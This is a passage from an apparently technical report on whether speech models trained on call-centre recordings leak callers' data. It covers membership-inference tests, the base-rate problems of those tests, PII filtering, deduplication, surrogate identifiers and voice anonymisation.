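The membership test's high score on LibriSpeech (0.938) may not indicate leakage, because the test had probably learned to recognise the dataset's training portion, which it could do even if the model had memorized nothing. File size, duration and word counts alone perfectly separated the recordings used in training from the others. The sound qualities reached 0.998, and their scores correlated strongly (0.78) with those of the test on Audio Flamingo 3.

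A call-centre vendor could easily make the same mistake. If it compares the 2025 calls in its training set with 2026 calls it never used, and the bank changed its greeting in January, any test that detects the greeting will look like a good membership test. To avoid this, the vendor can pick the held-out calls at random from the same weeks, branches and phone lines before training, and run a blind classifier anyway.

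SPGISpeech is the dataset most like business calls, although its speakers are mostly executives and analysts who know the public is listening. All three blind baselines scored close to 0.5 on it, so the comparison is fair. The membership test also scored close to 0.5 on both models. Dong and colleagues conclude that these models leak little about individual recordings.

That conclusion looks right for large models trained on huge collections, with some reservations. The researchers report only AUROC, and a test that identified about 4% of the members with certainty and guessed about the rest would also score 0.519. GigaSpeech doesn't fit the pattern, since the membership test beat the best blind baseline by 9 to 12 points. That gap might come from memorization or from a difference between the two portions that three simple classifiers missed (the dataset's makers transcribed them to different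 standards). The result is also weak evidence about what happens when a vendor fine-tunes such a model for several passes on a few thousand calls. Membership was far easier to detect in Teixeira and colleagues' model, which was trained for 60 passes on a much smaller dataset.

### Does the model link a voice to its words?

Dong and colleagues repeated the test on four datasets that they considered free of giveaway differences, after replacing the audio with silence, noise, or a synthetic version of the same content, which for the speech datasets was a synthetic voice reading the same words. On VoxPopuli, the AUROC for Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 0.620 with the original audio to 0.521 with silence, 0.539 with noise and 0.484 with the synthetic voice. They infer that the model memorizes only the pairing of a particular voice with particular words, not the words or the voice alone.

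If this is right, a model could connect Ruth, as a person, with what she said, which matters a great deal for her. But the data support it only weakly.

Of the four datasets, only VoxPopuli and NSynth show a sizeable signal, and in both, the training recordings differ from the others in ways that give away membership. Their best blind baselines scored 0.667 and 0.627, about the same as the membership test itself. If the test was detecting, say, a different microphone in the training portion, switching to a synthetic voice would remove that clue as thoroughly as it removes a memorized voice. However, the test's scores on VoxPopuli barely correlated with those of the blind sound-based baselines (0.07 and 0.08), so the two were not relying on the same features. The recordings could still differ in other ways.

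SPGISpeech is a fair comparison, but it shows almost no effect to explain. The AUROC for Audio Flamingo 3 fell from 0.519 to 0.498, and chance alone shifts an AUROC by about 0.01 with samples of this size. NSynth contains single musical notes, with no speaker and no words, yet its signal vanished under silence and noise just as VoxPopuli's did, so the signal lost there was not a link between a voice and its words.

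The synthetic voice also can't settle the question, because it changes the speaker, the microphone, the background noise, the pace and the pauses all at once. A better experiment would use software that converts one speaker's voice into another's while keeping the timing and the background, along with new sentences in the original voices. If the signal disappeared when only the voice changed, the researchers could link it to the voice.

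Better evidence that a model can tie words to one recording comes from text-to-speech models. Cai and colleagues gave their fine-tuned models a recording and its transcript and measured how faithfully the output reproduced the recording. For individual recordings, the AUROC was between 0.80 and 0.90. The test still worked when the recordings used in training and those left out came from the same speakers, so it wasn't only recognising voices. It depended on both the words and the audio. On one model, replacing some of the words with similar-sounding ones lowered the AUROC from 0.896 to 0.837, and supplying only part of the recording or a noisy copy lowered it to between 0.69 and 0.75. But the audio includes much besides the voice, and fine-tuning a text-to-speech model trains it to reproduce exactly these details. The link that Dong and colleagues propose is therefore plausible but unproven.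 They suggest filtering the training data by replacing speakers' voices, and the value of this step depends partly on whether they are right about the link.

### AudioTrace

In the tests so far, the tester has either the official transcript or a set of recordings known to be in the training data to learn from. The owner of a recording usually has neither, and also doesn't know what task the trainer used it for. *AudioTrace* (Sun, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) studies this harder case.

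Researchers collected 1,285 recordings, mainly news and conversation, from online videos published after 1 January 2026, and used models that predate the videos. They randomly chose 640 recordings for training and held out the other 645. Another AI model wrote a transcript, a caption and five to ten questions with answers for each training recording. The researchers then fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Omni, SALMONN-2 and Step-Audio-2-mini for three passes over the training data. The random split left little difference between the two sets, so three blind classifiers, which try to identify training recordings without using the fine-tuned models, were right only 51% to 53% of the time.

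Older tests, borrowed from text and video, had AUROCs between 0.49 and 0.53. AudioTrace does somewhat better by using questions the model writes itself. It prompts the model to write 30 questions about the recording, adds requests for a transcript and a caption, and measures how confident the model is in its answers. It then averages the two strongest results.

| Model | AUROC | Hit rate at 5% false alarms |
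|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni | 0.55 | 5.7% |
| SALMONN-2 | 0.59 | 9.9% |
| Step-Audio-2-mini | 0.60 | 10.4% |

Random guessing would have a hit rate of 5% in the last column, so AudioTrace is barely better than chance on Qwen2.5-Omni. Sun and colleagues describe the scores as statistical evidence of membership, not definitive proof, which seems fair.

The test became much stronger when it used the original training questions and answers. The AUROC rose to 0.82 on both models tested, with hit rates of 44% for Qwen2.5-Omni and 41% for SALMONN-2. Before fine-tuning, the same questions gave chance-level results, so the difference came from the training. Memorization of a recording seems to be detectable mainly with questions that ask for the same thing as the training questions. When AudioTrace used only its three questions closest to the training questions, its AUROC rose to 0.62 on Qwen2.5-Omni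 and 0.68 on SALMONN-2.

Outsiders are at less of a disadvantage when testing models trained on call recordings, because anyone can guess that a call-centre model has learned to transcribe a call, summarise it and fill in a form. Nobody outside the trainer could guess a training question about the third speaker in a podcast. Outsiders would still lack the exact wording of the instruction and the correct summary. An auditor working with the trainer has both and should use them, because they make the test stronger. If a supplier cites an AUROC near 0.5, the buyer should ask whether the tester used the training instructions and targets.

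More intensive fine-tuning made training recordings easier to detect. On SALMONN-2, the AUROC rose from 0.56 to 0.63 as the researchers went from one training pass to five, and from 0.56 to 0.67 as they trained more added weights. The versions with more added weights also transcribed new recordings more accurately and answered more questions correctly, so good performance on new calls doesn't show that a vendor's model is safe.

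Passing the recordings through an audio codec, which changes the waveform but not how it sounds, hardly affected the results, so Ruth's copy of a call would not need to match the vendor's exactly. Adding noise as loud as the speech reduced AudioTrace's performance almost to the level of guessing. A version that uses only the model's text, and measures how consistent its repeated answers are, scored 0.53 to 0.54 on Qwen2.5-Omni.

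### Why a positive result is usually wrong

Suppose a vendor used 1 call in every 100 that it handled, and a tester checks 10,000 calls with a test that catches 10% of members at a false-alarm rate of 5%, about what AudioTrace achieves on its two better models. Of the 100 calls that the vendor used, the test flags 10. Of the 9,900 that it didn't use, the test flags 495. Only 10 of the 505 flagged calls, about 2%, were in the training data. In general, if π is the share of calls used, H the hit rate and F the false-alarm rate, a positive result is right with probability

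πH ÷ (πH + (1 − π)F)

The test raises the chance that a given call was in the training data from 1% to 2%, which is some evidence but not enough to support an accusation.

The table repeats the calculation for stronger tests and for vendors that use more of their calls. The last row uses Teixeira and colleagues' best result.

| Test | 1 call in 100 used | 1 in 10 used | Half used |
|---|---|---|---|
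| AudioTrace (10% hits, 5% false alarms) | 2% | 18% | 67% |
| Known training questions (44% hits, 5% false alarms) | 8% | 49% | 90% |
| Best case, speech recognition (24% hits, 1% false alarms) | 20% | 73% | 96% |

The first column applies to an attacker searching for victims, and the last applies to Ruth if the vendor's terms suggest that it trains on most calls. Even then, a positive result would raise the chance that her call was used only from 50% to 67%, and a negative result from AudioTrace would lower it only to 49%. Banaei and colleagues report similar figures for text. When 0.2% of documents were in the training data and the false-alarm rate was 1%, fewer than 1% of the documents their test flagged actually were.

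All these figures depend on the tester knowing the false-alarm rate, which is doubtful for calls. Many calls resemble one another, and Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) found in *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* that such resemblance can make a test unreliable. They fine-tuned text models on news articles, many of which appear on several sites in slightly different versions. Their test was set to wrongly flag 1% of unused articles, but it flagged 99.7% of those that had a near-copy in the training data. Removing the closest copies before training didn't solve the problem, because the looser matches that remained still caused false alarms. Rewordings with the same meaning but different vocabulary caused far fewer, about 10% when the test was set to give 5%.

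In a call centre, the near-copies would be the agent's scripted greeting, the legal notice and the recorded menu. If a tester scores a whole call, these shared parts may make an unused call look as if it was used in training. The tester should score only the caller's own words, or compare the call with others that use the same script. Ruth's three calls about her dentist are a milder case, since she would have worded each differently. No one has repeated the experiment on speech.

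### Testing a speaker or a whole collection

A tester can combine weak evidence from many recordings into stronger evidence. A *speaker-level* test checks whether any recording of a person was in the training data, and *SLMIA-SR* (2023) explains that the tester's recordings of that person can be different from the ones used in training. This kind of test suits the debt-collection case because an attacker is much more likely to have Ruth's voicemail greeting than a recording of her call.

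An early version of this test, *The Audio Auditor* (2019), needed nine recordings per person and was right about 75% of the time. If it was equally accurate for members and non-members, and 1 person in 100 was in the training data, a positive result would be correct only 3% of the time. Teixeira and colleagues' speaker-level tests on their speech recognition model reached AUROCs of 0.81 to 0.85, but identified only 9% to 15% of the speakers in the training data at a 1% false alarm rate.

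The results for text-to-speech models are much worse for privacy. With one clip of a speaker, Cai and colleagues identified about 47% of the speakers in one model's training data at a 1% false alarm rate. With three clips they identified 82%, and with seven to nine about 95%. The tester needs no access to the model beyond its audio output. But that training set had fewer than 50 speakers, and each had contributed more than 100 sentences on average, read clearly in a studio. Ruth would contribute a few dozen sentences on a poor line to a set with perhaps a million callers. The bank's agents are much more exposed, since a single agent's voice may be on thousands of recordings. A vendor that builds a synthetic voice from calls should run the speaker test on agents as well as callers.

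*Dataset-level* tests check whether the trainer used a whole collection. They suit the bank, which has thousands of recordings and may want to know whether its vendor has broken the contract. *Membership and Dataset Inference Attacks on Large Audio Generative Models* (2025) applies this approach to models that generate audio, combining many weak signals into one statistical test. Banaei and colleagues tested the approach on text. Their test on single documents identified only 3.8% of members at a 1% false-alarm rate, but 13 matched pairs were enough to detect the use of a collection 80% of the time at a 5% false-alarm rate. They needed 87 pairs when the reference was the published earlier version of the model.

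The bank should compare calls that the vendor received with calls that it randomly kept from the vendor, for example by routing one in twenty through a different system. In the OLMo experiment, training on scientific papers raised the model's score on unseen papers by 0.042 per token, nearly twice the 0.023 that an average paper gained from being in the data itself. A model fine-tuned on other banks' calls will also do better on this bank's calls, even if the vendor never trained on them, so comparing the bank's calls with podcasts could implicate an innocent vendor. If the vendor uses differential privacy, that limits how well any of these tests can detect training on whatever unit it protects.

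### What a caller could prove today

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained on Your Data* that an ordinary membership test can never settle a dispute with the maker of a large commercial model. To show that a record's score is suspicious, an accuser has to know how it would score on a model trained without it, and only the trainer could build that model. Comparing the record with others known to be outside the training data doesn't help, because they may differ from it in some other way. The researchers accept three kinds of evidence: the model ranks a randomly chosen secret in the data unusually high, its output shows a statistical pattern hidden in the data, or it reproduces a long passage word for word.

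Ruth could try the first by drawing six random digits before she phones and mentioning them on the call. A model that wasn't trained on the call would rank her number among the top 10,000 of the million possibilities only 1% of the time. She would need an interface that scores text. The OpenAI experiments with planted codes suggest that she would probably learn nothing even if the vendor trained on the call, because the models hardly memorized codes that appeared in the input.

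If the bank's bot produced a long passage from Ruth's call, that would be convincing evidence that the call was used in training. Her full account number would also be convincing, if she could rule out that the bot had read it from a customer database. But no published test has recovered either from a model trained on calls, and Ruth would have to try through the bot, which gives her only text or speech.

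A regulator or a bank could do much better, because it can randomise. It might record 20 pairs of test calls by invented customers and flip a coin to decide which call of each pair to place through the vendor's system. After the vendor's next model update, it would score all 40 calls for how likely they were to have been used in training. If the vendor had not used the calls, the placed call would score higher in about half the pairs. In the OLMo experiment, the document used in training scored higher in 85% of pairs. The equivalent here would be 17 out of 20, and a result at least that high would occur by chance only about once in 800 attempts. The OLMo result depended on a nearly perfect reference model, so a real test would probably need more pairs, as well as an interface that returns probabilities.

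Without that kind of help, a caller who sues is better off asking the court to make the vendor disclose its list of training files, because no published membership test could replace that list for a single call. A plaintiff like Eliza Taylor, who may have to prove that ConverseNow actually used her recording, should not rely on testing the model.

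## Filtering and deduplicating recordings before training

Ruth could use a list of training files to check whether the vendor trained on her call, but by then the model may have memorized her account number. The vendor can reduce this risk before training by *filtering*, which removes personal identifiers from the recordings and everything derived from them, and *deduplication*, which removes repeated material. A model can't memorize a number that isn't in its training data, so a perfect filter would make most leakage tests unnecessary, but real filters miss some identifiers, often because of errors in the transcript.

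### From recording to filtered example

Filtering starts with a transcript, because most tools that look for names and numbers work on text. The transcription software also has to save each word's start and end times so that the vendor can find the same words in the audio.

A detector then marks the identifiers. Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source tool, combines fixed patterns, such as the format of an email address, with a model that labels names and places. Newer systems prompt a language model instead. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* (2026) describes one that runs locally, so no transcript goes to an outside service. *RedactOR* (Singh, Dzialo and colleagues, 2025) describes another, which Oracle uses on clinical records. Its language model processes each passage twice, and the software masks what the first pass found so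 that the second has to find only the rest. The model also returns a few neighbouring words with each identifier, so the software can remove the 76 in "76 years old" and keep the 76 in "76 mg".

Next, the software deletes or replaces each marked passage in the transcript, the form, the summary and the agent's notes. It needs to cover all four because redacting only the input makes memorization more likely, as the planted codes showed.

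The software then mutes the same passages in the audio. Word timings are slightly off, so Singh and colleagues mute an extra 100 to 200 milliseconds on each side. Transcription software also skips some words. To find them, their system looks for stretches where somebody is speaking but the transcript is blank, and a language model judges from the surrounding words whether an identifier belongs there. For example, a blank after "my surname is" probably hides a name. On Oracle's clinical recordings, this step raised *recall*, the share of identifiers the filter finds, by about 10%. Most of the extra muted audio was background noise or typing, so little of use was lost.

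Unlike clinical recordings, phone calls can contain keypad tones. When a caller enters an account number, each key makes its own tone, and simple software can turn the tones back into digits. The tones don't appear in a transcript, and a search for speech the transcript missed won't find them, so removing them takes a separate step.

Some businesses redact personal details during the call. *A Survey on Current Trends and Recent Advances in Text Anonymization* (2025) describes Trustera, which does this in call centres. If the redaction works, the vendor never stores the unredacted audio. But a live tool has less time and context than one that processes finished recordings, since it may have to decide about a word before the speaker has finished the sentence.

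### How transcription errors hide identifiers

Suppose the software transcribes Ruth's introduction as "this is ruth call away". The detector misses her surname because it has been transcribed as an ordinary verb. She then reads out "four oh seven one", the agent says "mm-hm", and she continues with "eight two, sorry, eight two six three". A pattern that matches eight digits in a row misses the number.

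Mistakes like these are common in call transcripts. *Call2Instruct* (2026), which turns call-centre recordings into fine-tuning data, attributes them to noisy lines, missing punctuation and capital letters, hesitations, repetitions and self-corrections. *Auto Review* (2025), on extracting facts from phone calls, reports a reference number whose opening "Sabrina" was transcribed as "Rina", and long numbers that lost or gained a digit.

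A misheard identifier can still reveal private information. "Rina" reveals little about Sabrina, but an account number missing one digit is almost as useful to a thief as the whole number, because only 73 eight-digit numbers can produce a given seven-digit one by losing a digit. The original also stays in the recording, because the software didn't recognize it as something to mute.

A vendor may point to its transcription software's low word error rate as evidence that few names are garbled. But that rate counts a wrong surname no more heavily than a wrong "um". *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* proposes counting only the words that belong to names, places, dates and similar details:

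entity error rate = (entity words replaced + entity words dropped) ÷ entity words spoken

The study deliberately degraded recordings of European Parliament speeches, then compared the word error rate with the entity error rate. When the damage was severe, the word error rate was usually higher, so it exaggerated how well the names were hidden. When the damage was light, the entity error rate could be higher. A poor phone line is probably closer to light damage, so a vendor's overall error rate may understate how many names are mistranscribed and never reach its detector.

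### How many identifiers detectors find

Recent public scores for detectors come mostly from material that only resembles customer calls, and the tests don't all measure the same thing.

Roller, Czehmann and colleagues (2026), in *DialogPII*, had a language model write 147 conversations, including calls to insurers, and translated them into ten more languages. A detector trained on some of these conversations had an F1 score of 95.1 out of 100 on other English ones and 91.3 on average across all the languages. F1 accounts for both missed identifiers and false alarms, and here it ignored the identifier's category and accepted partial matches. The detector was tested on the conversations as written, with no transcription errors. Reviewers also complained that the same names and places kept recurring, which may have raised the scores, since a detector finds names more easily when it has already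 seen them.

Roller and colleagues then had synthetic voices read the conversations aloud and transcribed the audio with Whisper. When they tried to transfer their labels to the transcripts automatically, 7.2% needed manual checking, rising to about 14% to 15% in Arabic and Hindi. These rates roughly measure how often transcription alters an identifier, even with clean synthetic speech.

Tests on other material are less encouraging. *Utility-Preserving De-Identification for Math Tutoring* (2026) rechecked tutoring transcripts that the provider had already filtered with Presidio and found 159 names still in them. Presidio had also removed many harmless numbers, since more than 90% of the passages it had marked as phone numbers were not phone numbers. On the 200 documents of *RedactionBench* (2026), the best systems, frontier models with tools, averaged 0.71 on a score related to F1.

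A system that finds most identifiers can still leave some in many documents. On 100 written clinical notes, Singh and colleagues' system found 95% of the identifiers but removed all of them from only 79% of the notes. The best commercial product they tested found 99% of the identifiers and removed all of them from 90% of the notes.

### What stays in 100,000 calls

Suppose a vendor filters 100,000 calls that contain four identifiers each. The transcription is correct for 90% of the identifiers, and the detector catches 95% of those and half of the garbled ones. These assumed rates are in line with the published tests.

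| | Identifiers | Caught | Left in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transcribed correctly | 360,000 | 342,000 | 18,000 |
| Garbled | 40,000 | 20,000 | 20,000 |
| Total | 400,000 | 362,000 | 38,000 |

The filter misses 38,000 identifiers, or 9.5% of the total. If the misses are random, about a third of the calls still contain at least one identifier. In practice the misses would probably cluster in calls with bad connections, so fewer calls would be affected but each would contain more identifiers.

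Even a detector that caught 99% of the correctly transcribed identifiers would leave 23,600 identifiers, 20,000 of them garbled in the transcript. Only better transcription, or a search for speech missing from the transcript, would reduce those 20,000.

The supplier of this filter could truthfully advertise 95% recall if it had tested the detector on correct transcripts, but recall is 90.5% when measured against what callers actually said. A buyer should therefore ask how the advertised figure was measured. *AI Knowledge Assist* (2025) used a month of call transcripts from 20 clients of Dialpad, a business phone company, after anonymising them with Google's Cloud Data Loss Prevention service. The number of identifiers left in those transcripts depends on how well the service works on Dialpad's transcripts, rather than on its score on clean text.

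### Checking a sample

A reviewer has to compare the filtered files with the original audio to find the detector's true miss rate, because someone reading only the transcripts will overlook the same garbled names the detector did.

Listening to 500 calls takes about 48 hours, since the Dialpad transcripts average 855 words, or nearly six minutes of speech. In the example, those calls would contain about 2,000 identifiers, and the reviewer would find about 190 that had not been removed, enough to estimate the share missed to within a percentage point or two. If the reviewer found none, the true share could still be about 0.15%, or 600 identifiers in the whole collection. The sample should include plenty of calls with bad lines, strong accents and spelled-out names, and the vendor should report results for each of those groups separately.

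The bank can also run a cheap automatic check on every call, because it already knows each caller's name and account number. It can search the filtered transcript for anything similar. *Is Word Error Rate Enough?* uses a similarity score for this purpose:

similarity = 100 × 2 × matching letters ÷ total letters in both words

"Calloway" and the misspelling "Callaway" share seven letters in order, so 14 of their 16 letters match and they score 87.5. "Carraway" scores 62.5. The study suggests a cut-off between 60 and 80, because below 40 nearly everything matches. The same method catches an account number that lost a digit. But it finds only details that the bank has on file, so it would miss the names of the dentist and sister Ruth mentions.

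### Does filtering reduce leakage?

Jagielski and colleagues ran the most direct test of filtering by pretraining new versions of their audio-only speech encoder with different defences and repeating the noise-masking attack on about 1,000 recordings.

As a filtering defence, researchers transcribed the whole pretraining collection and dropped every utterance in which a name followed a title such as "mister". To deduplicate, they removed the most repeated phrases of three, four or five words until they had cut a set share of the data. They also tried inserting short silences and mixing in background noise during pretraining to teach the encoder not to fill gaps with words.

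| Defence during pretraining | Word error rate | Exact names recovered, clean / harder recordings |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0% | 1.6% / 1.5% |
| Utterances with names removed | 4.4% | 0% / 0.3% |
| Short silences | 4.0% | 2.9% / 1.3% |
| Background noise | 4.6% | 0.4% / 0.4% |
| Silences and background noise | 4.0% | 0.1% / 0.3% |
| Repeated three-word phrases removed (35% of data) | 4.0% | 0.6% / 1.1% |
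| Repeated four-word phrases removed (10% of data) | 4.0% | 2.3% / 1.3% |
| Repeated five-word phrases removed (5% of data) | 4.0% | 1.6% / 1.3% |

Removing names cut exact recovery to 0.3%, which the researchers attribute to gaps in their name filter or errors in their transcripts. The same two problems leave identifiers in call recordings. The attacked model still wrote some name for 10% to 12% of recordings, barely fewer than before, perhaps because names without titles had stayed in the data.

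Combining silences and background noise did about as well without reducing accuracy, but it gives weaker assurance because the names were still in the pretraining data. The defence may only have made the encoder resistant to this kind of attack. In the 2022 study, similar changes made one at a time failed against some kinds of noise.

Small differences between the rows mean little, because one percentage point across the whole test is only about ten recordings. But no version of deduplication came close to the result of removing names.

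For audio without transcripts, a trainer can apply this defence by dropping the whole stretch in which a caller gives her details. The rest of the call still supplies the general speech that the encoder needs. A form-filling model, however, has to learn from the stretch in which the caller gives her name and number.

Furukawa and Oprea measured how much worse filtering makes a dialogue model. They ran Presidio over their medical and legal conversations and fine-tuned new models on the filtered text. The figures below count a detail as found even if Presidio gave it the wrong category.

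| Detail | Share of real details that Presidio masked | Share of its masks that covered a real detail |
|---|---|---|
| Email address | 100% | 100% |
| Phone number | 99% | 99% |
| Name | 100% | 69% |
| Date | 100% | 13% |
| Location | 62% | 56% |

Presidio left 38% of locations in the text, and home cities were among the details that Furukawa and Oprea's attack recovered most often. It also mistook ZIP codes and medicine doses for dates and masked them. In Ruth's call, the same kind of error could remove the $312 payment she rang about. Furukawa and Oprea report almost identical figures for the medical and legal data, which is surprising for such different conversations, so the exact percentages deserve some caution.

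The models trained on the masked text scored only slightly worse on general measures of quality, but they often failed at tasks, such as editing a letter, that required personal details the user had just supplied. The unfiltered models always wrote a usable answer. The filtered models did so for 64.3% of medical requests and 84.8% of legal ones, and otherwise wrote labels such as "PERSON" in place of names.

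Furukawa and Oprea did not report an attack on the filtered models. Their test shows how many details Presidio leaves in and how much it reduces the models' usefulness, but not how much it reduces leakage. Judging by the masking rates, Presidio should reduce leakage of email addresses much more than leakage of cities.

### Replacing details with invented ones

The trainer can avoid stray labels by replacing each identifier with an invented value of the same kind, called a *surrogate*. For example, Ruth Calloway becomes Helen Marsh, and 40718263 becomes a number that the bank has never issued. The training calls then contain ordinary names and numbers, so they don't teach the model to write "PERSON". Singh and colleagues added surrogates to their system because their scientists found data with surrogates easier to use for training and debugging.

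Surrogates also protect the identifiers the filter missed. If the vendor uses labels instead, every name the model produces from the calls is real. In the example of 100,000 calls, surrogates would mix the 38,000 real identifiers with 362,000 invented ones. An identifier that an attacker recovered from the weights would be real less than one time in ten, and the attacker would struggle to tell which ones were real. This protection is weaker for details an attacker can check, such as an email address he can write to.

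Replacement names have to be consistent within a call. If the transcript has Helen Marsh and the form has Joan Pike, the model learns to write a name it cannot copy from the transcript. It may memorize the invented name, which harms nobody, but it may also learn to make up customers' details. Singh and colleagues group related mentions, so "Wilson" and "Dr. Adam Wilson" become "Chang" and "Dr. Kevin Chang".

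Their system also stores replacements for reuse, which keeps a patient's records consistent across documents. Someone training a model on calls may prefer a new replacement for each call. If Ruth is renamed Helen Marsh in all three of her calls, anyone who identifies her in one has identified her in the others.

Replacing real names with surrogates can backfire in speech recognition. If the vendor mutes "Calloway" in the audio and writes "Marsh" in the transcript, the model learns to write a plausible name wherever the audio has a gap, which is the behavior that noise-masking attacks use to extract names. The transcript should have a gap where the audio does, or a synthetic voice should speak the new name.

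### Changing the voice

Redaction leaves Ruth's voice in the recording, and her voice alone could identify her. *Task-adaptive anonymisation enables privacy-preserving sharing of clinical speech data* describes two ways to replace it. The first shifts the voice's pitch or resonances, or uses a neural network to convert it into another voice. Both techniques keep the timing, so the software can then use the original word timings to cover the identifiers with noise. The second discards the recording and generates new speech from the transcript after masking the identifiers.

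Generated speech solves much of the problem of garbled identifiers. If the transcript renders Ruth's surname as "call away", the new voice says "call away", and the sound of her surname is gone from the training set. The audio also matches the transcript, so the model never has to predict words that aren't in the audio. But the new recordings lose the line noise, hesitations and accents that a call-centre model needs to handle, and the model will learn the transcription software's mistakes. *Toward Complete Speaker Anonymization* (2026) notes that systems which transcribe speech and speak it again protect privacy well but make the result less useful.

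It is not yet clear how much changing the voices in training recordings reduces memorization. Dong and colleagues recommend it, but they changed only the recordings they played to finished models, and did not compare a model trained on changed voices with one trained on the originals. The noise-masking results give some reason to expect a benefit, since nearly all the leakage there required the original recording. If Ruth's voice is changed before training, even someone with a copy of her real call doesn't have the recording the model learned from.

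As with surrogate names, a fresh voice for each call would keep the model from linking Ruth's three calls by their sound.

### Why deduplication removes scripts and leaves callers

Repetition strengthens memorization, so removing repeats seems an obvious defence. The trainer can do this at three levels. *Exact deduplication* removes identical files. It is easy and worth doing, because the same call may be stored in two systems or the vendor may have exported it twice. *Near-duplicate deduplication* removes one of any two calls that share most of their wording. *Phrase-level deduplication* removes short sequences of words that recur anywhere in the collection.

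Deduplication does little to protect a repeat caller. Ruth's three calls about her dentist are not identical, so exact deduplication keeps all of them. Suppose two of them run to 855 words each and share 120 words of greeting and legal notice. Counting the shared part once, the two calls contain 1,590 words, so they overlap by about 8%. A typical near-duplicate rule might require 80%, and would keep both. Phrase-level deduplication has a different problem, because "thank you for calling" may occur 100,000 times and "Ruth Calloway" nine. A program that removes the most repeated phrases first would cut the bank's entire script before it reached her name.

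When Jagielski and colleagues cut 35% of their audiobook data to remove repeated three-word phrases, they deduplicated only about 5% of the three-word phrases that contained names. (Their description of the method gives 1%.) They point out that earlier successes with deduplication involved whole records or long passages, whereas a name is a small part of a record.

Lowering the threshold until it catches Ruth would remove much of the data, because harmless details repeat more than personal ones. Batan Arachchige, Vatsalan and colleagues (2025), in *CTIGuardian*, found the same problem in reports on cyberattacks. Port numbers and software versions leaked more than email or IP addresses, probably because common values such as port 80 appear in so many records. They judged that removing these repeats would make the data less useful. In bank calls, the equivalents are the names of branches, products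 and big retailers, which the model needs to know.

Deduplicating the script still helps somewhat. It keeps the model from using capacity on the greeting, and it makes membership tests easier to interpret because unrelated calls share less text. To protect repeat callers, the vendor should count by person instead of by phrase. It can group calls by account before filtering, keep only a few from each group, and discard the grouping key. Someone who calls every week about a disputed debt would then contribute perhaps three calls to the training set instead of fifty.

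### One call, many examples

Even if the vendor keeps only one of Ruth's calls, it can repeat her details many times when it prepares the training data. Trainers usually give a booking or form-filling bot a separate example for each turn, and each target contains the full record up to that point. Zhang and colleagues explain that in a ten-turn conversation, a preference the customer states in the first turn is in all ten targets unless she changes it.

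To check whether this affected what they could extract, they counted how often each record that their attack recovered correctly appeared in the training data. The count fell steeply as the records grew longer.

The details given early in a booking call are the type of food or the day of travel, while those given early in a bank call are the answers to the security questions. Ruth's call has thirty agent replies, and she gives her account number just before the fifth, so a record updated at every reply would include the number in 26 targets. With three such calls and four passes over the data, the model would be trained to write her number 312 times, compared with 12 if it filled in one form at the end of each call.

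If her number is also in the conversation history, the model can copy it, and the experiments with visible codes suggest that even 312 repetitions might do little harm. If the filter removed the number from the history but missed it in the record, the risk is much greater, because one pass over one call would repeat it more times than it took for the redacted bank codes to reach maximum exposure. Each example has a slightly longer history than the last, so no two are identical and deduplication will not remove them.

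Zhang and colleagues propose two changes, neither of which they tested. The first is to train on each conversation as a single example. The record at each turn would then list only what changed in that turn, so Ruth's number would appear in one target per call. Training on whole conversations takes more memory and leaves fewer examples to learn from. The second is to swap values at random to encourage copying, which would also reduce repetition. If the trainer draws a new account number for each example and changes it in both the history and the record, Ruth's real number need not appear at all.

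A vendor that can't change its training method can at least leave the identity fields out of the running record and add them once, at the end of the call. Ordinary software could also copy those fields from the bank's database, so the model would not need to produce them.

### Callers who are identifiable without a name

A caller might tell the agent that she is the head teacher of the village school, that her husband died in the ferry accident in June, and that she needs to close his account. A filter may remove her name, her number and the date, but anyone in the village could still identify her.

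Indirect clues to a person's identity are common in conversation. In Roller and colleagues' English dialogues, which include therapy sessions as well as customer calls, annotators marked 2,088 mentions of jobs and personal relationships, compared with 782 email addresses, phone numbers and identification codes. Unlike most, their labelling scheme covers jobs and relationships. They say that it still does not guarantee anonymity, and that it leaves out some indirect clues because annotators find it hard to agree on them.

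Deleting every mention of a job or relative would still leave the ferry accident in the text, and it would remove the reason for the call. A more thorough filter would have a language model rewrite the passage so that the caller becomes "a customer who has lost a family member". Roller and colleagues mention earlier work that rewrites long telephone conversations in this way. A vendor with plenty of calls could more simply discard any call in which the customer talks at length about her life.

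Language models also make it easier to follow such clues. Furukawa and Oprea cite a 2026 study by Lermen and colleagues in which language models found identifying details in large collections of text and used them to unmask people online. A story that only neighbours would once have recognised may now lead a stranger to a local news report. If a bot trained on the call repeats the story, searching its output for names and numbers will not detect the leak.

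### Synthetic conversations

A developer can avoid using real calls altogether by having a language model invent the conversations. Roller and colleagues did this because real dialogues are hard to share. The main drawback was repetition. The model kept producing the same names, places and plots, even when given different characters, and they had to vary the cities and edit the results by hand. Reviewers still rated the variety of names and details only 3.5 out of 5 on average. A speech recognition model trained on such calls would encounter few unusual surnames, and a detector trained on them might miss those names.

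Synthetic conversations based on real calls are more lifelike but can contain details from those calls. *A benchmark for joint dialogue satisfaction, emotion recognition, and emotion state transition* (2026) describes 90,000 telecom conversations made by imitating transcripts of recorded calls. The results might have contained real phone and ID numbers, so these were replaced with a marker. When a supplier says that its training data is synthetic, a buyer should ask what data the generator was trained on or prompted with. A generator fine-tuned on real calls could have memorized some of them, so it needs the same leakage tests as any other model.

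Surrogates and invented conversations suit different purposes. Replacing identifiers with surrogates keeps the untidiness of real calls, but it also leaves in any life stories and missed identifiers. Conversations that a model invents from scratch contain no real callers, but they are tidier than real speech and may not include the problems customers call about.

*INSURE-Dial* (2026) combines the two approaches in a dataset of 1,000 invented insurance calls and 50 real ones. Its makers removed the identifiers from the real transcripts and checked them by hand, and the health system that supplied the calls reviewed each one before release. The dataset includes no audio because its makers considered releasing it infeasible on privacy grounds.

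A vendor could teach the bot the task with invented calls and then fine-tune it on a few hundred real ones that people have checked. The vendor should avoid making many passes over the real calls, because small datasets and long training both increase memorization, and many passes would repeat anything the reviewers missed in the final stage of training.

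## Training with clipped gradients and differential privacy

Filters miss some identifiers, so a vendor also needs a training method that limits what the model retains from them. *Gradient clipping* caps how far one example can move the model's weights in a training step. *Differential privacy* adds random noise on top of the cap, which gives a mathematical limit on how much anyone can learn from the finished model about one recording or one person. The noise also makes the model worse, by an amount that depends largely on how many people's calls the vendor has.

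### One private training step

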